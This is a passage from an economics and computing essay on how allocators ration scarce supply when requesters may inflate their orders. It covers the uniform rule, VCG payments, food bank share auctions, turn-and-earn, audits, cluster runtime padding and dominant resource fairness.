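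Truthful orders can also lead to less supply. Cachon and Lariviere find that a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that retailers can manipulate than under a truthful one. The likely reason is that inflated orders make the capacity easier to sell. If the supplier builds 130 units and honest orders total 120, it is left with 10. But retailers that don't know whether supply will be short may inflate their orders as a precaution, which lets the supplier sell all 130. This gives the supplier more reason to build capacity, and the retailers then face fewer real shortages.

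Switching to a truthful rule can therefore lower the profits of the supplier, the whole supply chain and even the retailers, which no longer have to inflate their orders. Cachon and Lariviere conclude that truth-telling is not always desirable, but they don't claim that manipulation is generally better. The result depends on the supplier being able to choose its capacity. An allocator dividing a fixed stock of masks or this week's computing time gets no extra supply by tolerating inflated requests.

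Even when the supplier builds more, its capacity will look far too small next to the orders it receives. An outside observer who compared the two would overestimate how much the supplier was underinvesting.

### When surplus costs the requester nothing

The case for the uniform rule depends heavily on single-peaked preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when preferences are unrestricted and there are more than two options, the only truthful voting schemes let one voter decide everything.

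Preferences stop being single-peaked if surplus units don't make the requester worse off. For example, the smallest requester needs 20 units. Under the uniform rule, it gets 20 if it orders 20 and 30 if it orders 90. If it can leave the extra 10 unused without any harm, it has no reason to prefer either order. Ordering 20 is still at least as good as any other order, so the rule still meets the definition of truthful, but it now relies on the requester choosing the honest order from several equally good ones.

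Its choice affects the other two. If it orders 90, each requester gets 30, and the other two each lose 5 units that nobody uses. A requester that is unsure how much it will need, or that picks a large round number, would do this without intending to deceive.

In principle, honesty is strictly better than ordering more if surplus units leave a requester even slightly worse off, but in practice so small a loss is weak protection. Players in the laboratory often made mistakes when they had little to lose, and a requester that loses almost nothing from surplus units can over-order just as carelessly. The allocator can strengthen the incentive, for example by charging for unused units or by letting a requester that returns them early have more later.

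The allocator is worse off if requesters can use every additional unit. If two reports led to different amounts, a requester that always prefers more would send the one that led to the larger amount, whatever its situation. A truthful rule therefore has to give it the same amount whatever it reports about itself, so the allocator gains nothing by asking.

Under the uniform rule, all three requesters order 90 and get 30 each, which is still a reasonable way to divide 90 units when the allocator knows nothing about their needs. But asking no longer helps the allocator, because requesters with small needs no longer leave units for the others. In *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness*, Chatterji, Massó and Serizawa (2025) say the assumption that requesters can have enough is indispensable to their analysis of such rules.

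The size of each need relative to the supply also matters. If the three requesters needed 100, 200 and 300 units and the allocator had 90, each would want all 90, and honest reports would be no more useful than dishonest ones for dividing the stock. Honest reports could still help the allocator decide how much more to buy.

### Needs that come in batches

The uniform rule can fail even when surplus leaves a requester worse off, if the requester's benefit does not rise steadily towards its best amount. Suppose the requester that needs 60 units is a factory that uses them in batches of 20. An honest order brings it 35 units, enough for one batch, with 15 left over to store. It does better by ordering 20, which gets it one batch with nothing left over.

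So it understates its need. The three orders are now 20, 40 and 20. The allocator fills them all and has 10 units left over, so the orders make it look as if there is no shortage.

Chatterji and colleagues show how much of the single-peaked shape a truthful rule requires. They consider rules that never leave a requester worse off than its entitlement, an amount it can always have by asking for it. The rules must use only each requester's best amount, and in a shortage they may not give anyone more than that. If such a rule is truthful for a wide enough variety of preferences, those preferences must have a certain shape.

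In the example, a natural entitlement is an equal share of 30. A requester whose best amount is 60 must then not prefer a smaller amount to a larger one within the range from 30 to 60, and must not prefer any amount below 30 to 30. The condition does not restrict how it compares 70 with 80, or 10 with 20. The factory violates the condition because it prefers 20 units to 30. Chatterji and colleagues also prove the converse, that preferences of this shape always allow a truthful rule with these properties.

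Real preferences are unlikely to be perfectly single-peaked, but only a fairly small part of that condition matters, which helps most allocators. An allocator that knows the batch size can also solve the factory's problem by handing out whole batches.

Dividing several goods at once is harder. Chatterji and colleagues note that even if preferences have the right shape, no rule can be truthful, be efficient and leave everyone at least as well off as their entitlement in every good would. An allocator that caps each good separately gives up efficiency, because two requesters may end up with shares they would both prefer to swap.

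### Retailers that sell to the same customers

So far each requester has cared only about its own share. A retailer that competes with another also cares how much its rival gets, because a rival with less to sell is a weaker competitor. Liu (2012), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*, shows that this concern can make retailers inflate their orders even under the uniform rule.

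In one of his examples, rescaled here to convenient units, two shops buy the same product for $0.90 each. The stronger shop can charge $6.00 minus one cent for every unit the two sell in total, and the weaker shop can charge $4.50 minus the same amount. With unlimited supply, the stronger shop orders 220 units and the weaker one 70, and neither could gain by changing only its own order.

Now suppose the supplier has 300 units, which is enough for both orders. If the weaker shop orders 150 instead of 70, the orders add up to 370, and the uniform rule splits the 300 units equally:

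| | Weaker shop orders 70 | Weaker shop orders 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger shop's units | 220 | 150 |
| Weaker shop's units | 70 | 150 |
| Stronger shop's profit | $484 | $315 |
| Weaker shop's profit | $49 | $90 |

The weaker shop nearly doubles its profit by creating a shortage. With unlimited supply, selling another 80 units would have lowered its price by 80 cents and eliminated its profit. With the shortage, 70 of those units come from its rival, so total sales rise by only 10 units and the price falls by 10 cents.

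By Liu's formula, the weaker shop has this incentive until capacity reaches about 330 units, although 290 would fill both honest orders. The proportional and linear rules do worse. Under either rule, a shop can take almost the entire supply by ordering enough, and honest orders are not an equilibrium until capacity reaches about 384 units.

Liu assumes that shops sell everything they receive. A shop that could leave stock unsold might behave somewhat differently, but he argues that the main conclusions would be the same. He also assumes that each shop knows the other's costs and prices, which makes it much easier to see when creating a shortage will be profitable.

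The supplier may not mind, because in the example it sells 300 units instead of 290, more than it would sell with unlimited capacity. Li and colleagues find that a supplier with two competing retailers does better with a priority order than with the uniform or proportional rule, whichever retailer comes first. The supplier earns most when it puts the retailer with more market power first.

Retailers can be induced to order honestly even when they compete. In *Capacity Allocation Under Retail Competition*, Cho and Tang (2014) derive exactly when the uniform rule fails to prevent inflated orders among two or more competing retailers, and use those conditions to design a rule that removes the incentive to inflate. On average, the retailers and the supply chain as a whole earn more under this rule than under the uniform rule, though the supplier can earn less. Like Liu, Cho and Tang assume that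 the retailers know everything relevant about each other.

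## Prices, budgets, past use and audits

Under the uniform rule, a requester held to the cap neither gains nor loses by exaggerating, and the allocator can't tell how badly a shortfall would hurt that requester. If exaggerating leaves a requester worse off, the allocator can safely give larger shares to those with larger unmet needs, but each way of penalizing exaggeration gives requesters something new to exploit.

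### Paying for the loss to others

The three shops that need 20, 40 and 60 units lose least in total if they share the 90 units in proportion to their needs, but the proportional rule invites them to exaggerate. A suitable payment removes that incentive. In a *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973, the allocator picks the division with the lowest total cost according to the reports. It then charges each requester the loss it causes the others:

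payment = (others' cost with the requester present) − (others' cost without it)

As before, a shop that needs n units and is s units short loses 1.5s²/n. If all three shops report their needs honestly, they receive 15, 30 and 45 units, and the two smaller shops lose a total of 5.6. Without the largest shop, they would have received everything they needed and lost nothing, so the largest shop pays 5.6. The table shows how the largest shop would do if it reported a different need.

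| Reported need | Share | Cost of being short | Payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 14.4 | 0.9 | 15.3 |
| 60 (honest) | 45 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 90 | 54 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| 120 | 60 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

Reporting 120 still gets the shop the 60 units it needs, but its payment rises by three times what it saves. The payment discourages exaggeration because the shop's own cost plus its payment equals everybody's total cost minus what the others would lose without the shop, which the shop can't influence. The shop therefore does best when the total is as low as possible, and the allocator can only minimize the total if the shop reports its real need.

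VCG does not charge a fixed price per unit. The smallest shop pays 7.9 for 15 units, more than the largest pays for 45. This is because 30 units would go unused without the largest shop, whereas without the smallest, the other two would still be 10 units short.

The payments can also exceed the value of the better allocation. Compared with the uniform rule, the three shops together save 5.3 in shortage costs but pay 21. If a supplier keeps the money, the payments only move wealth from the shops to the supplier. If the payments are replaced by something that benefits nobody, such as making requesters waste time, the uniform rule is better overall.

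Requesters can also gain by colluding. If the two smaller shops pose as a single shop that needs 60 units, they receive 45 units, which they can split into 15 and 30 as before, but together they pay 5.6 instead of 15.4.

### Computing tasks that arrive one at a time

A VCG auction needs all the requests at once, but a provider of computing time often has to answer each one as it arrives. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider that must accept or reject each task when it arrives. The task's owner reports its value, how long it will run and how much of each resource it needs. If the provider accepts the task, the owner pays the lowest value at which the provider would have accepted it, given the rest of the report.

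Suppose that threshold is 6. The owner of a task worth 10 pays 6 whether they claim 10 or 20. The owner of a task worth 4 could get it accepted by claiming 7, but would then pay 6 and lose 2. Owners also gain nothing by asking for more time or processors than they need, as long as a larger request never makes acceptance easier. If they ask for too little, the task doesn't finish and they still pay.

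Choosing which tasks to accept is harder than setting the payment. Suppose valuable tasks need both a processor and a graphics card, while a minor task needs only the processor. The provider should accept the minor task if the card is busy, since no valuable task could start, but may do better by refusing it if the card is free. Dehghan and colleagues train a neural network to make these decisions. They design it so that a higher reported value can never turn an acceptance into a refusal, and a longer or larger request can never turn a refusal into an acceptance.

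In a simulation with two such pairs of resources, the network achieved 97.8 percent of an upper bound on the total value of completed tasks. First come, first served achieved 89.0 percent, and a simpler learned rule achieved 93.8 percent. The simulation includes an interaction that the simpler rule can't represent, and Dehghan and colleagues find that simpler rules remain competitive elsewhere. They assume that owners can't misreport a task's arrival time. An owner whose task can wait might hold it back until the provider is less busy and the threshold falls.

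Prices that respond to demand can also be manipulated. Suppose a processor costs 9 this hour, and next hour it will cost 12 if a particular job buys it now, or 9 otherwise. The job values the processor at 10 now and 15 next hour. If it buys both times, it gains 1 and then 3, for a total of 4. If it pretends not to need the processor now and buys only next hour, it gains 6.

In *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025) show that VCG payments alone don't prevent misreporting, because they remove only the immediate benefit of lying. They freeze the internal prices for long stretches and add occasional randomized rounds, so that an agent loses more now from a false report than it can gain later.

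In the resulting equilibrium, requesters report almost honestly in nearly every round. This is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness because it depends on what the other requesters do, but the allocator loses very little value. Under the better of Dai and colleagues' two mechanisms, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only about double it. An allocator that doesn't know in advance how values are distributed can't beat that rate even when everyone is honest.

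Researchers have also proposed VCG auctions for distributing work among language-model agents. In *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), clients send tasks to agents with limited capacity. A central program predicts the quality, delay and cost of each possible match, then chooses the set of matches with the greatest total value after costs. Each client pays the cost of its own task plus the loss it causes other clients. If two clients value the only free place at 10 and 7, and serving either costs 2, the first gets the place and pays 7, which is the service cost of 2 plus the net value of 5 that the second client loses.

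In simulations, this system reduced the average cost of service by 35 percent, which is evidence of efficient routing but not of honest reporting. Liu and colleagues say their design guarantees truthful reports of capability, but they assume that agents report their costs honestly and examine only the clients' incentives. The payments collected from clients may also differ from what the agents are owed.

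### Forecasts that commit the buyer

The chip maker in the earlier studies could inflate its soft orders because it could cancel them for free. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract that removes this freedom in stages. The buyer sends its first forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it may change the figure by up to 30 percent, and four weeks after that by up to 15 percent. The last figure is a binding order. Hewlett-Packard, Sun and Lands' End used such contracts.

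After a first forecast of 100 units, the buyer can reduce its order to 70 and then to 59.5, but no further. The supplier can therefore start work on 59 units even if it doesn't trust the buyer. A buyer that needs 60 units and forecasts 200 would have to take at least 119.

But if the buyer forecasts 100, it can still get down to 60 without paying anything. The contract lets a buyer inflate its first forecast by as much as 68 percent for free, and a buyer that wants the supplier to have spare capacity ready will use that allowance. Narrower limits would reduce the inflation but would also make it harder for an honest buyer to respond to news about demand.

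A buyer that expects high demand may want to commit itself, because otherwise the supplier won't believe its forecast. Cachon and Lariviere (2001), in *Contracting to Assure Supply*, consider a manufacturer that depends on a single supplier for a critical component. The manufacturer sends a forecast and offers a contract, the supplier builds capacity, and the manufacturer places its final order once it knows more about demand. The supply chain does best if the forecast is honest, but the supplier will believe a high forecast only if it comes with terms that a manufacturer expecting low demand would not offer.

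Özer and Wei (2006), in *Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information*, work out two contracts that achieve this. In one, the manufacturer pays a fee to reserve capacity, and in the other it places a firm order before the supplier secures capacity.

A fee can separate the two kinds of manufacturer. Suppose 40 extra units of capacity are worth 200 to a manufacturer that turns out to need them. A manufacturer with good prospects has an 80 percent chance of needing them, so it would pay up to 160. One with poor prospects has a 20 percent chance and would pay up to 40. If the fee is 100, only the first reserves the capacity, so the supplier learns which kind it is dealing with.

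The fee no longer separates manufacturers with good prospects from those with poor ones if capacity is valuable for another reason. A manufacturer with poor prospects might gain 70 by keeping the 40 units from a competitor. The reservation would then be worth 110 to it, so it would pay the fee for capacity it probably won't use.

### Artificial money for food banks

Some allocators can't or don't want to charge money. Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States, worried that cash prices would favour the food banks best at raising funds. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue, which had four to six hours to answer. A food bank that refused lost its place just as if it had accepted. The charity knew little about what each food bank already had, and it offered potatoes to one in Idaho that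 had a warehouse full of them.

*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the auctions that replaced the queue. Food banks bid for truckloads with an artificial currency called shares, which they can't use for anything else. Each food bank's budget depends roughly on the number of poor people in its area. Twice a day the food banks submit sealed bids, and the winner of each truckload pays what it bid. Every night the system redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks, again according to need.

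Suppose two food banks have 100 shares each and can bid on a load of cereal and a load of milk. The first bids 75 on cereal and 25 on milk because it needs cereal more, and the second does the opposite, so each wins the load it prefers. If the first exaggerates its need for milk and bids 80, it wins the milk but has only 20 shares left to bid on cereal, and the second wins the cereal with its bid of 25. If the food banks reported their needs on a questionnaire instead, the first could mark both loads as urgent without giving anything up.

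The bids reflected differences that the queue did not account for. A food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal, mostly because food banks already had so much produce from other donors. Food banks that concentrated on cheaper food received 66 percent more of it than under the queue, and 10 percent more of the expensive food. They could buy more of both partly because better-supplied food banks left some of their shares unspent, which kept prices down.

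Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that reallocating the food raised its value by 21 percent, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by collecting food from closer by. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds of food, although it is harder to attribute all of that increase to the auctions. The auctions clearly account for part of it, the roughly 12 million pounds a year that food banks put up for sale from their own surplus.

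In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened if the queue had continued. The estimated benefit of the auctions was equal to that of a 32.7 percent increase in the amount of food. About 36 percent of the improvement came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and 48 percent came from offering many loads at once instead of one after another. In the simulated queue, food banks were about three times as willing to accept any given load, because they didn't know when they would be offered another. This resembles hoarding, and it is less necessary when food banks see a full list of loads every day.

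The auctions were still running in November 2025, when a food bank in Missouri won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

The auctions don't make bids truthful, because winners pay their own bids. A food bank willing to give up 5,000 shares for a load should bid only what it expects to need to win. Prendergast argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, which would have reduced this kind of understatement, but other members of the design group preferred a rule that was easier to understand.

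A budget also can't reveal how much a food bank needs overall, because bids only show how it ranks one load against another. Feeding America gets the overall figure from poverty statistics, which food banks can't inflate. Food banks could appeal to a committee for extra shares, but none had done so by the time of Prendergast's 2017 article. If each food bank's budget had depended on what it said it needed, food banks would have exaggerated their needs to get more shares instead of more food.

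Prendergast gives two reasons why artificial money worked here but is rare elsewhere. First, more than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that sees nothing it wants can expect something better soon. Second, food banks stay in the system indefinitely. A food bank about to close would have no use for leftover shares, so it might as well bid them all on whatever was available. Some computing clusters use similar credits, and a user with a single project likewise has little reason to save them.

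### Rewarding past sales

An allocator can also rely on requesters' past behavior instead of their stated needs. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing scarce goods according to each retailer's share of sales in the previous period, as General Motors did with its dealers. A dealer then gains nothing by inflating its current order.

Most car makers used a version of this called *turn-and-earn*, in which a dealer earns its next vehicle by selling ("turning") one now. A lot of money could be at stake. In the late 1990s, General Motors made a gross profit of about $9,000 on each GMC Suburban and could not build enough, so customers often waited months.

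*Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) models two dealers in different regions, who compete for cars but not for customers. Demand is low in the first period and may be high in the second. For the second period, the manufacturer reserves cars equal to the difference in first-period sales for the dealer that sold more, then splits the rest equally between the two. Each extra sale in the first period therefore brings a dealer half a car more in the second.

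Suppose the manufacturer can build 100 cars per period, and a dealer that sells q cars earns q(80 − q) in a slow period and q(180 − q) in a busy one. If past sales don't count, each dealer sells 40 cars in the slow period. In a busy period each would like 90 but gets 50. Once past sales count, an extra sale now gets a dealer another half a car in a busy period, which is worth about 40. If the chance of a busy period is one in four, that adds about 10 to expected future profit. Dealers therefore keep selling past 40 cars until the last one loses them 10, which happens at 45.

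Since both dealers do this, each still receives 50 cars if the busy period comes, and each has given up 25 in profit for no advantage. The manufacturer has sold 10 more cars, and if it earns 20 on each, its gain of 200 exceeds the dealers' combined loss of 50. Cachon and Lariviere find that the manufacturer typically gains more than the dealers lose when capacity is only mildly tight. When capacity is very tight, an extra car in the busy period is so valuable that dealers sacrifice more in the slow period than the manufacturer gains. These results hold even if dealers can store cars.

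Turn-and-earn thus replaces false orders with real but excessive sales. In *Capacity Allocation over a Long Horizon*, Lu and Lariviere (2012) find that it can also steady orders over many periods, as dealers absorb local swings in demand instead of passing them on. One dealer may become the sales leader, but a period of extremely low demand can wipe out its lead.

Past sales are a good basis for allocation only if they are hard to fake. A car dealer has to find a customer for each sale, but if an allocator rewarded past use of processors, a requester could earn credit by running pointless calculations. This would take the requester little effort and might do considerable harm to everyone else. Past sales are also a poor guide to the needs of a requester whose circumstances have changed, so car makers often made exceptions for new dealers and for those that had lost sales to floods or blizzards.

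### When an audit deters exaggeration

An audit compares a report with evidence of the real need. Let G be what a requester gains by exaggerating, F the penalty if the allocator catches it, and π the chance of being caught. If the requester keeps its gain either way, exaggerating is worth G − πF on average. Honesty is the better choice when

πF > G

Under the proportional rule, the largest shop saved G = 5.6 by ordering 120 units instead of 60. If its chance of being caught, π, is 10 percent, the penalty F must be more than 56 to deter the exaggeration. If the shop also loses the gain when caught, the condition becomes πF > (1 − π)G, and a penalty of 51 is enough. The chance of being caught is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit detects the exaggeration. If audits miss half of all exaggerations, the allocator has to audit twice as often or double the penalty.

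The calculation so far assumes that honest requesters always pass. But even an honest shop has slow weeks. The largest shop needs 60 units because its demand could be anything from 0 to 80. Suppose the allocator fines any audited shop that sold less than half of what it ordered. If the shop orders 60 units, it fails when demand is below 30, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. If it orders 120, it fails 75 percent of the time. Only the difference between these figures deters exaggeration. With an audit rate a, a failure rate d for exaggerators and a failure rate f for honest shops, the condition is

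a(d − f)F > G

With one shop in ten audited, the fine now has to exceed 150. An honest shop would pay an average of 5.6 in undeserved fines, as much as it could have gained by exaggerating.

The fine also has to deter small exaggerations, which are harder to detect. If the shop orders 70 units instead of 60, it saves 2.3 in shortage costs, while a fine of 150 costs it only 0.9 more on average. An audit that stops the largest exaggerations can therefore leave small ones profitable.

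Better evidence helps more than larger fines. An auditor who knew that the shop's demand could never exceed 80 could prove that an order for 120 was inflated, and would never fine an honest shop. Such proof requires a record of the original request and evidence of the need behind it that the requester can't alter. Usage records alone aren't enough if the requester can use up its surplus on something worthless before the audit.

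The allocator must also be able and willing to impose the penalty. If the most it can take from the largest shop is 20, it has to catch exaggeration more than 28 percent of the time. A threat to cut off an exaggerating hospital during an epidemic would deter nobody if everyone knew the allocator wouldn't carry it out.

### What each method requires

VCG payments and reservation fees need transferable value, which means requesters must be able to hand over money or something else they care about. Artificial currency avoids this requirement but needs a long horizon to give requesters a reason to save. Turn-and-earn also needs a long horizon, and the allocator must be able to verify use. Audits can work with a requester that appears only once, but they require evidence of its need and an enforceable penalty. A binding forecast works only if the supplier can make the buyer pay for what it ordered.

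None of these methods will work if a requester appears only once, spends nothing of its own and leaves no reliable record of what it needed. The allocator can still set a cap that doesn't depend on the size of the request, but it won't learn how urgent the need is.

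## Padded requests in shared computing clusters

A computing cluster's scheduler logs both what each job requested and what it then used, a record that FEMA and the suppliers of chip-making machines lacked. Clusters are also the closest established case to AI agents, which ask for the same processors, memory and time. In these logs, users often request about twice what they use. Most of this padding does not look like shortage gaming, though, because users pad even when a larger request can make them wait longer.

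### How a scheduler uses a runtime estimate

On a typical supercomputer, a user submits a job along with the number of processors it needs and an estimate of how long it will run. Suppose a cluster has 10 processors, and one job will occupy 6 of them for another three hours. The next job in the queue needs 8, so it has to wait. If the scheduler served jobs strictly in order, the other 4 processors would stand idle.

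Most schedulers avoid this waste by *backfilling*. The scheduler reserves eight processors for the waiting job, starting in three hours, and lets later jobs run on idle processors if they are due to finish by then. A four-processor job can start at once if its estimate is two hours, but not if it is four. The plan works only if jobs finish on time, so the scheduler kills any job that exceeds its estimate.

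In the rationing game, a retailer gets more by exaggerating its order, but a cluster user who asks for four hours instead of two may start later. A user who wanted to start sooner would understate the runtime, which can work if the program saves its progress and can resume after the scheduler kills it.

### Safety margins and shortage gaming

Users may still have good reason to ask for more time than they expect to use. Suppose a job takes two hours nine times out of ten, and five hours when the network is slow. If the scheduler kills the job, the user loses a day. Asking for five hours instead of two avoids a 10 percent chance of losing 24 hours, which saves 2.4 hours on average. The longer request is therefore better unless it adds more than 2.4 hours to the wait. A user who always makes it will use only 46 percent of the requested time on average, without misreporting anything.

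The extra three hours are a *safety margin*, an allowance for the chance that a job needs more than usual. A safety margin is part of a requester's need, just as the newsvendor's need includes 20 units more than she expects to sell. The user would ask for it even if no one else were using the cluster, whereas shortage gaming makes sense only when others want the same supply. An allocator could check for gaming by seeing whether padding grows when the cluster gets busy.

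Some users pad their requests to avoid the effort of estimating, not to leave a safety margin. If a longer estimate has no downside for them, they may just ask for 24 hours. That is more than they need by the definition used here, since they wouldn't ask for 24 hours if they bore the consequences of the excess. But it isn't shortage gaming, because they aren't trying to get a larger or earlier share.

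### How much users overestimate

*Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2* (Mu'alem and Feitelson, 2001) compares users' estimates with actual runtimes for about 175,000 jobs on three supercomputers. Between 4 and 13 percent of jobs, depending on the machine, used exactly the time they had requested. The scheduler had killed nearly all of these jobs for running out of time, so the exact matches were not a sign of careful planning.

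Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and finished normally, accuracy (the share of the requested time that a job used) was spread about evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Roughly half of these jobs used less than half of their requested time, and about one in ten used less than a tenth. These logs date from 1996 to 2000, but the pattern seems general. *Job Scheduling in High Performance Computing* (2021) reports an average accuracy below 60 percent on many production systems.

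A few users seem to have asked for too little time on purpose. On the Swedish machine, up to a quarter of the jobs that ran out of time had requested exactly four hours, the longest run allowed during the day. Some of these may have been long jobs that saved their progress and continued in a later slot, but the logs don't show how many.

Mu'alem and Feitelson conclude that users care much more about keeping their jobs from being killed than about helping the scheduler. That concern does not seem to fully explain why runtime estimates are inaccurate. In *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?* (2004), Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues removed the threat of killed jobs and offered a reward for accuracy. About half of the users gave a better estimate, but average accuracy hardly improved.

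Many users apparently don't know how long their jobs will take. They also tend to pick round numbers such as one hour, and about 90 percent of jobs use the same 20 values, according to Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*. Users can't report information they don't have, so a rule that made honesty their best strategy would not have made these estimates accurate.

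### Whether padding slows everyone down

For a while, researchers thought inaccurate estimates might be good for a cluster. When Mu'alem and Feitelson doubled every estimate in their simulations, the average time from a job's submission to its completion fell by 1 to 11 percent.

Tsafrir and colleagues explain why doubling runtime estimates shortens average waits. The scheduler reserves a later start for the job at the head of the queue, which leaves more room for short jobs to go first. Short jobs no longer wait behind long ones, but the job at the head of the queue waits longer. Doubling perfectly accurate estimates helps even more than doubling the users' own, so the benefit doesn't come from the users' mistakes. A scheduler can get the same benefit without doubling estimates by backfilling the shortest jobs first.

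Tsafrir and colleagues also point out that schedulers use a job's runtime estimate for two purposes. They use it to predict when processors will be free, which works best with a typical runtime, and to set the time at which they may kill the job, for which users want a generous limit. When Mu'alem and Feitelson tried replacing users' estimates with forecasts based on similar past jobs, the scheduler would have killed 19 percent of the jobs too early.

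The solution is to keep the user's estimate as the time limit but schedule the job using a prediction, the average runtime of that user's last two completed jobs. If those took 50 and 70 minutes and the user now asks for four hours, the scheduler plans for one hour but kills the job only after four. If the job is still running after an hour, the scheduler switches to the user's estimate.

Without this correction, the scheduler calculates that the overdue job's processors should already be free, so it keeps reserving them for the next job immediately and largely stops backfilling. In simulations without the correction, predictions were up to twice as accurate as users' estimates, yet performance was up to ten times worse. With the correction, performance improved, and users could keep their safety margins without distorting the schedule.

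### Limits based on observed use

Cloud systems have the same problem with processors and memory. Users set a limit on how much each program may use, and the system slows down or kills a program that reaches its limit. Users therefore set limits higher than their programs need.

Google's Autopilot sets the limits itself, based on each program's recent use. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) report in *Autopilot* that programs under its control left 23 percent of their limits unused, compared with 46 percent for programs with limits set by hand. Autopilot also cut the number of programs severely affected by running out of memory by a factor of ten. At the time, the programs it managed accounted for over 48 percent of the computing resources in use at Google.

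Failures became rarer with smaller margins, which excess caution alone would not explain. This suggests that operators gave too much room to programs that didn't need it and too little to some that did. The 23 percent is also a rough benchmark for an honest margin, because Autopilot gains nothing from getting a program a larger share. By that standard, only about a third of the unused capacity under manual limits was reasonable insurance. A program that uses 54 units of a manual limit of 100 leaves 46 unused. With a 23 percent margin, its limit would be about 70, leaving only 16 unused.

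Even accurate requests add up to more capacity than programs use at once, because programs rarely peak at the same time. Ten programs that each occasionally need 4 processors would request 40 in total, but a machine with 25 might almost always be enough. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) predicted the combined peak on each of a set of Google machines and let the scheduler accept requests totalling more than the machine's capacity. This increased usable processor capacity by 10 to 16 percent.

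### Dominant resource fairness

*Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes two cases of users gaming schedulers. A cloud provider had separate quotas for the two stages of a common kind of data processing: "map" tasks, which work on pieces of the data, and "reduce" tasks, which combine the results. Users who found the map quota too low disguised their map tasks as reduce tasks. In the other case, a search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 percent of the time, and users ran useless loops to raise that figure. The paper doesn't name the companies or say how common these tricks were.

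One response to padded requests is a rule called *dominant resource fairness* (DRF), which *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) describes as widely adopted on computing clusters. DRF was designed for jobs that need several resources in different proportions. When there is only one resource, it is the same as the uniform rule.

Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Both users want to run as many tasks as possible.

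One of A's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 4/18, or 2/9, of the memory. Memory is the larger fraction, so it is A's *dominant resource*. One of B's tasks takes 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. A user's *dominant share* is the fraction of the dominant resource that the user holds, and DRF makes these shares equal. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, then

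2x/9 = 3y/9

so y = 2x/3. The processors run out first, when x + 3y = 9. This gives x = 3 and y = 2. A has 3 processors and 12 GB, B has 6 processors and 2 GB, and each has a dominant share of two thirds.

In practice, the scheduler starts a task for the user with the smaller dominant share whenever there is room, so it doesn't need to solve equations. Here it would start tasks for A, B, A, B and A, which uses all 9 processors.

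The table shows what A could achieve by reporting different needs per task, if we allow fractions of a task.

| A's report per task | A receives | Tasks A can actually run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (honest) | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 1 processor, 8 GB | 1.8 processors, 14.4 GB | 1.8 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 2 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |

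Every false report gives A more of one resource and less of the other. To run more than three tasks, A would need more than 12 GB, over two thirds of the memory. DRF would then raise B's dominant share above two thirds as well, so B would hold more than 6 processors and A would have fewer than 3, which isn't enough for three tasks.

When an allocator divides a single resource among users who can always use more, it learns nothing by asking how much they want. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) instead asks users for the proportions of resources their tasks need, such as CPU and memory. A user who lies about these proportions receives a mixture that doesn't fit the tasks. This depends on the proportions being fixed, and a program that can save memory by doing more computation has no single true proportion to report.

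A market can be easier to manipulate than DRF. Ghodsi and colleagues compare DRF with a market in which each user starts with an equal share of every resource and trades. In the same cluster, B would get 55 percent of the processors by reporting its needs honestly and 60 percent by claiming to need 2 GB of memory per task instead of 1. The false claim makes memory scarcer, so A can run fewer tasks, which frees processors for B.

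A scheduler that tries to maximise hardware use also rewards lying. If two users each need 1 processor and 2 GB per task on a cluster with 100 processors and 100 GB, memory runs out while half the processors are idle. A user who claims to need 2 processors per task appears to use the idle ones, so the scheduler favours that user.

### Why memory of past rounds weakens truthfulness

DRF considers only current requests. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) shows with an example why this can be unfair over time. Three users each contribute one machine to a shared pool. Two of them want 2 machines each in each of three rounds. The third wants none in the first two rounds and 6 in the last.

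Equal sharing in each round gives the first two users 1.5 machines each in rounds one and two, and gives everyone 1 in round three. The totals are 4, 4 and 1, although each user wanted 6. Users can't gain by misreporting their needs under this rule, but the third user lent out a machine twice and got nothing back.

A scheme called Karma, which Vuppalapati and colleagues published in 2023, keeps track of such loans. Users earn credits when others borrow their unused share, and lose credits when they borrow. Unlike the food banks' artificial currency, the credits require no bidding. As Zahedi and Freeman describe the scheme, it guarantees each user a fraction α of their own contribution in every round, then gives what remains to the users who have received least so far. In the example, the choice of α matters only in the last round:

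| Guaranteed fraction α | Machines in the last round | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 1 |
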